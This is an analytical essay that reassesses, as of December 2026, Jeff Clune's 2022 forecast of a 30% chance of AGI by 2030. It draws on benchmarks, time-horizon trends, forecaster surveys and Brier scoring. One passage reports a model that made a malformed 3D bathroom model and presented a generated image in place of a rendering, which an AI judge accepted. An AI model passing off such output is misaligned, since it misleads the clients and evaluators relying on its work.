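Chomsky complained that language models "make no distinction between possible and impossible languages". Human grammars depend on how words group into phrases. No known language has a rule that works by counting, such as putting the past-tense marker exactly four words after the verb. Chomsky thinks children never consider such rules because of how the mind is built. A model that learns such rules as easily as real grammar can't explain why human languages are the way they are, and improving the model so that it learns more languages would make it a worse explanation.

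This is an empirical claim, though he presented it as a fact about how the systems work, and within days the blog post *AI DEBATE 3* raised the question of whether anyone knew it to be true. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* by training small GPT-2 models on ordinary English and on altered versions of the same text, some with the words shuffled, some partly reversed and some with a counting rule for verbs. The models learned ordinary English most efficiently, although the gap was much smaller for the counting rules than for random shuffling.

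Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025) then repeated the method with more languages and more alterations in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*. In most cases GPT-2 learned the impossible version about as easily as the real one. Chomsky's claim was therefore too sweeping, but the wider test supports his main point. Both experiments used a 2019 model design, so they are weak evidence about the models of 2026. They also have almost no bearing on Clune's forecast, because a machine can do a translator's job without learning language as a child does.

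### Marcus's other bets

Marcus's bets with other people show more clearly than his reply to Clune what he thought AI would fail to do. His 2022 offer to Musk, who had said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029, set five tests:

- follow a film and explain what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
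- turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check

Musk would win if AI passed at least three of the tests by 2029. Marcus put up $100,000 and others raised the stake to $500,000, but Musk never accepted. Only the cooking test needs a robot, so software alone could have won Musk the bet. The proof test looks closest to being passed, although it requires AI to formalise arbitrary proofs from the literature, which may be harder than formalising its own.

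Marcus made the bet with Brundage at the end of 2024, and it is still open. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Four of the tasks resemble tests from the Musk offer. The others include writing legal briefs without invented cases, learning new video games within hours, and making Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help. Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so Marcus should expect to profit unless he thinks Brundage has more than about a 91% chance of winning. The tasks are therefore better evidence of Marcus's views than the odds are. His insistence on Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof could matter here too, since the judges may have to decide how much human help counts as "little".

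### How 30% compared with other forecasts in 2022

Clune's number was high for the time, but other forecasters were predicting different events. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 738 machine learning researchers that summer. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2059. Metaculus had two AGI questions. The easier one required a single system to pass a Turing test, do well on two written tests and learn an old video game. The harder one added a longer Turing test and the assembly of a model car. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast "transformative" AI, roughly AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She brought her median forward from 2050 to 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*,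 published in August 2022.

| Forecast | What had to happen | Probability or date |
|---|---|---|
| Clune, December 2022 | AI capable of more than half of economically valuable human work | 30% by 2030 |
| Cotra, August 2022 | Transformative AI | 15% by 2030, 50% by 2040 |
| AI Impacts survey, summer 2022 | Machines better and cheaper than workers at every task | 50% by 2059 |
| Metaculus, easier question, late 2022 | One system passes four tests | Median about 2027 |
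| Metaculus, harder question, late 2022 | Long Turing test, exams and a model car | Median in the late 2030s |

Clune's 30% is twice Cotra's 15% for the same date, but the two don't necessarily conflict. AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution could almost certainly do half of human work, so anyone who agreed with Cotra should have given Clune's event at least 15%. They could also have given it 30%, because AI might be able to do half of human work before it had transformed anything. Wording alone can change a forecast by much more than that. When AI Impacts asked about the full automation of every occupation, the researchers' 50% date was 2164, more than a century later than when it asked about every task.

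## How does the forecast look in December 2026?

No test measures the share of economically valuable work that AI can do, so Clune's forecast has to be judged on narrower tests. AI matches experienced professionals on most of the office tasks in the test most favorable to AI, but it completes fewer than a sixth of the paid freelance projects in a harder one.

### Office tasks and freelance projects

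OpenAI released GDPval, the more generous test, in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their work and answered them. Others in the same field then compared the AI's answer with the human one without knowing which was which. In OpenAI's updated results, the best model tied with or beat the expert in about 74% of comparisons.

This seems to put AI past Clune's 50% line, but GDPval leaves out part of each job. *GDPval* (2025) explains that OpenAI picked occupations that contribute heavily to wages and are "predominantly digital", meaning at least 60% of their tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, are digital. Social workers and police supervisors both qualify. Suppose an occupation only just qualifies, and AI matches the experts on 74% of its digital tasks but can do none of the others. AI could then do 0.74 × 0.6, or about 44%, of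 the job.

Brand and Burnham (2026) of the research organisation Epoch AI argue in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that GDPval's tasks are also too well defined and self-contained for high scores to show that AI can take over a whole profession. An accountant has to find out what the client needs before preparing a spreadsheet, but in a GDPval task those needs are already known.

Newer GDPval rankings mostly compare models with each other. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, against 1600 for a reference model. The ratings work like chess ratings, so Opus 5.5 should win about 82% of comparisons with the reference model. They don't measure how either model would do against a person. Newer models aren't always better at this work. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor on an earlier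 version of the ranking, according to Artificial Analysis.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, is closer to a real job. It consists of 240 projects from the freelance market, such as floor plans, animated adverts and web apps. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts them at more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, so the average project took about 25 hours and cost nearly $600. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished product. Human judges decide whether it is at least as good as the professional's.

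The best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety reported in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. If the odds of success kept growing at the same rate, AI would complete half of the projects by early 2027. This projection is probably too optimistic, because the newer models also had better tools and a second agent to criticise their drafts, and the remaining projects may be harder.

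Human judges caught failures that an AI judge missed. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that agreed well with people on older models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed only 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 made a malformed 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to produce an attractive picture instead of rendering the model. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this, and AI agents are still poor at using such software.

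The index probably understates what AI can do in an ordinary office, because it includes so much 3D modelling, video and design. But AI also fell short on Epoch AI's own work, which is mostly research and writing. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. So AI is already good at many computer tasks, but it probably can't yet do half of all computer work to the standard an employer would expect.

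The share of work AI can do may reach 50% gradually. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on over 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based job tasks. It found that AI mostly improves across many tasks at once, with little evidence of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. If that continues, the share should rise visibly before it reaches 50%.

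### Do longer tasks mean more jobs?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. It first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the model's results, which we can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the human time, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the predicted chance of success is one half.

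METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, which METR added to the chart in August 2025, a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR had warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. On the original chart, the horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, starting from GPT-5's level, it would pass 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, by the end of 2028.

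The growth rate is better established than the horizon itself. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a measured horizon of 10 hours could really be anything from about 4 to 23 hours. Fithian (2026) adds in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that models could go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them thirty are about equally difficult for AI. The early part of the trend therefore overstates how much models improved, though this matters less for the recent part.

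The main difficulty is that the tasks are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't let AI automate all jobs. The human completion times come from people new to the project, who are slower than someone who knows it well. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score.

The November update included some tasks that depend on judgement, and models did much worse on them. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Time horizons don't work for the Remote Labor Index, where success doesn't fall as projects get longer, because AI can finish some long coding jobs in minutes and still fail to transcribe a short piece of music. A longer horizon is therefore strong evidence of progress in software but a poor guide to how many other jobs AI can do.

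### AI at work inside the AI companies

AI companies use their own models heavily, so their records show what AI does outside tests. In September 2026 more than twenty researchers warned in a University of Cambridge paper that automated AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", with years of progress in months or less. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Stan (2026) described the paper in *The window for action may close*. It cites Anthropic's figures that AI did 1% of the company's research and development with only light human supervision in March and 26% in August.

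This evidence is the closest to Clune's podcast wording, in which AI is "doing" the work, and a rise of 25 points in five months is very fast. But it comes from one company, Anthropic, describing its own work, which is mostly programming, the work AI does best. Anthropic also benefits commercially if people believe its models are this useful. A law firm or a school would probably have a much lower figure.

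Data from OpenAI and Google look less impressive. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' records with METR's trend. Extending that trend, Naam estimated that the strongest models of September 2026 should complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. That is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon in Google's (about 9 minutes). The gaps shrank to 33 and 41 times when he used estimates for the models the companies were using. Some of the remaining gap may come from requests that nobody could have completed, and staff may keep easy work out of the data by doing it themselves. Even so, a thirtyfold gap is a good reason not to read METR's horizons as the length of real assignments that employees can safely hand over.

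Writing the code is also only part of the work. By May 2026 AI was writing more than 80% of the approved code at Anthropic, Stan reported, yet in August it still did only 26% of the company's research and development with light supervision. Even when AI speeds up coding a great deal, output may rise much less. If coding is a fraction *f* of the work behind a software release, and AI makes coding *k* times as fast while everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of

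1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*).

If coding is 40% of software development and AI makes it three times as fast, output rises by only about 36%. Even instant coding would raise output by only about 67%, because people would still have to decide what to build and then test and review the code. Software development therefore shouldn't count as work AI can do just because AI can write the code.

### Counting the work that needs a body

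How close AI is to Clune's threshold depends most on whether physical work counts. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020), the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home. They used surveys of what each job involves and ruled out occupations that require, for example, working outdoors or operating vehicles. The jobs that people could do from home account for 46% of wages.

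An AI that could do all remote work would cover about 46% of US wages, which falls just short if the forecast means half of all work. If the forecast means half of remote work, the threshold is only 23% of all wages, and the same AI could do twice what is required.

The remaining jobs also include some computer work, such as writing nursing notes and preparing builders' quotes. AI that could do all the remote jobs would need only 4 of the other 54 percentage points, or about 7% of the remaining work by value, to reach half. So software alone could meet the literal definition in the United States, but only if it could do nearly all computer work. Dingel and Neiman found that people can do a smaller share of jobs from home in poorer countries, so the literal definition would be harder to meet for the world as a whole.

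Robots would make up the difference sooner, but they are behind. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several US cities, but no robot can yet do the whole job of a plumber or a care worker. In a 2025 conversation between Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, who both worked at Epoch AI, Barnett suggested assembling IKEA furniture as a fair test. Almost anyone can do it, which may be why it is hard for machines. Erdil argued that when people differ little in an ability, evolution has probably refined it over a long time. People differ enormously at chess, which evolution never selected for, and computers overtook them decades ago.

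### What forecasters expect now

The shortest prominent timeline comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Such AI could do far more than half of computer work, and it would arrive two or three years before Clune's deadline.

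Their biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast from the AI Futures Project's model had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues were right to revise a model that had missed so badly, but the new forecast depends heavily on one uncertain estimate. Outsiders can't check that estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

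The philosopher Toby Ord expects a longer wait. In July 2026 he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that AGI could easily be more than a decade away, and gave 2038 as his median for transformative AI. He defined this as AI that could take over the world and that at least doubles the speed of scientific progress. He also said he couldn't rule it out within nine months.

Ord compared a superintelligent system fresh from training to a brilliant graduate. Nobody would make that graduate head of Apple, because the job takes relationships, trust and experience of how the company works. He thought such a system might need from six months to twenty years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. This is a good argument against AI quickly taking over every job, but a weaker one against Clune's forecast, since much paid work is junior or routine.

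Erdil put the date later still. When he and Barnett compared forecasts in 2025, Erdil said that AI able to do any job that can in principle be done remotely was about 30 years away, partly because models had improved far less at carrying out plans than at mathematics. He had said 40 years in November 2023, and later admitted that he had been too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics and about AI companies' revenue. Barnett's median forecast for AI that could drive 30% annual economic growth was 10 to 15 years, or perhaps less.

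Erdil's forecast doesn't directly contradict Clune's. AI could do half of all work and still miss Erdil's milestone because it couldn't do one particular remote job. Erdil also spoke before AI's largest results in mathematics and before Anthropic's reported jump to 26%. But someone who expects AI to need another thirty years for the hardest remote jobs probably doesn't expect it to do almost all computer work by 2030, which the literal version of Clune's definition would require.

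### What the 30% should be now

Clune's forecast covered eight years, and four have passed. If the chance of AGI was the same in each year, then the chance of getting through all eight without it was 0.7, and the chance for any four was √0.7, or about 0.84. Someone who started at 30% and learned only that AGI hadn't arrived by December 2026 would now put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 1 − √0.7, or about 16%.

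However, a constant yearly chance doesn't fit Clune's reasons very well. He expected better methods and more computing power to build on each other, which would put most of the chance of AGI near the end of the period. If the underlying rate doubled every year, about 94% of the total would fall in the last four years, and the 30% would have dropped only to about 28% by December 2026. The early years without AGI would then be almost no evidence against his forecast.

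Forecasters have also learned much besides the fact that AGI hasn't arrived. This other evidence would raise the estimate from 16% back to 30% if it were about 2.2 times as likely in a world where AGI comes by 2030 as in one where it doesn't. To raise the estimate to 50%, it would have to be about five times as likely.

For computer work alone, a factor of five seems modest. The best score on whole freelance projects has risen sixfold in under a year, and task horizons are growing about eightfold a year. Both trends are roughly what we should expect if AI is four years from doing half of this work, and they would be surprising if progress were about to stall well short of half. The poor results on judgement tasks are evidence against reaching half by then, but four years is a long time at this pace. On this reading, AGI by the end of 2030 is probably more likely than not.

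The case is much weaker if all paid work counts. AI would then need to do nearly all computer work or make rapid progress in robotics, and success at coding and mathematics is weak evidence that it will do either. A factor of about two is easier to defend, and would put the chance back near Clune's original 30%. These are rough judgements, and a deliberate slowdown could lower both. Lifland and colleagues assumed no slowdown when they forecast that AI research would be fully automated in 2027, but OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models once in autumn 2026.

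### How the forecast will score

Forecasters often grade probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If someone believes the chance is *p* but announces *q*, the score they expect is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²,

which is lowest when *q* equals *p*, so the rule rewards honesty. The table compares Clune's forecast with an invented sceptic's 5% and with a coin toss.

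| Forecast | Score if AGI arrives by 2030 | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (Clune) | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 5% (illustrative sceptic) | 0.90 | 0.0025 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Clune would beat the sceptic by about 0.41 if AGI arrives and lose by about 0.09 if it doesn't. His expected score is therefore better whenever the true chance is above 17.5%, halfway between the two forecasts. The estimate based only on the passage of time is 16%, just below that threshold, while both estimates that include the evidence since 2022 are above it.

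Clune gave AGI by 2030 only a 30% chance, so he would get a worse score if it arrived than if it didn't. If AI can do most computer work by the end of 2030 but little physical work, a judge who counts only computer work would decide that AGI had arrived and give him 0.49, while a judge who counts all paid work would decide that it hadn't and give him 0.09.
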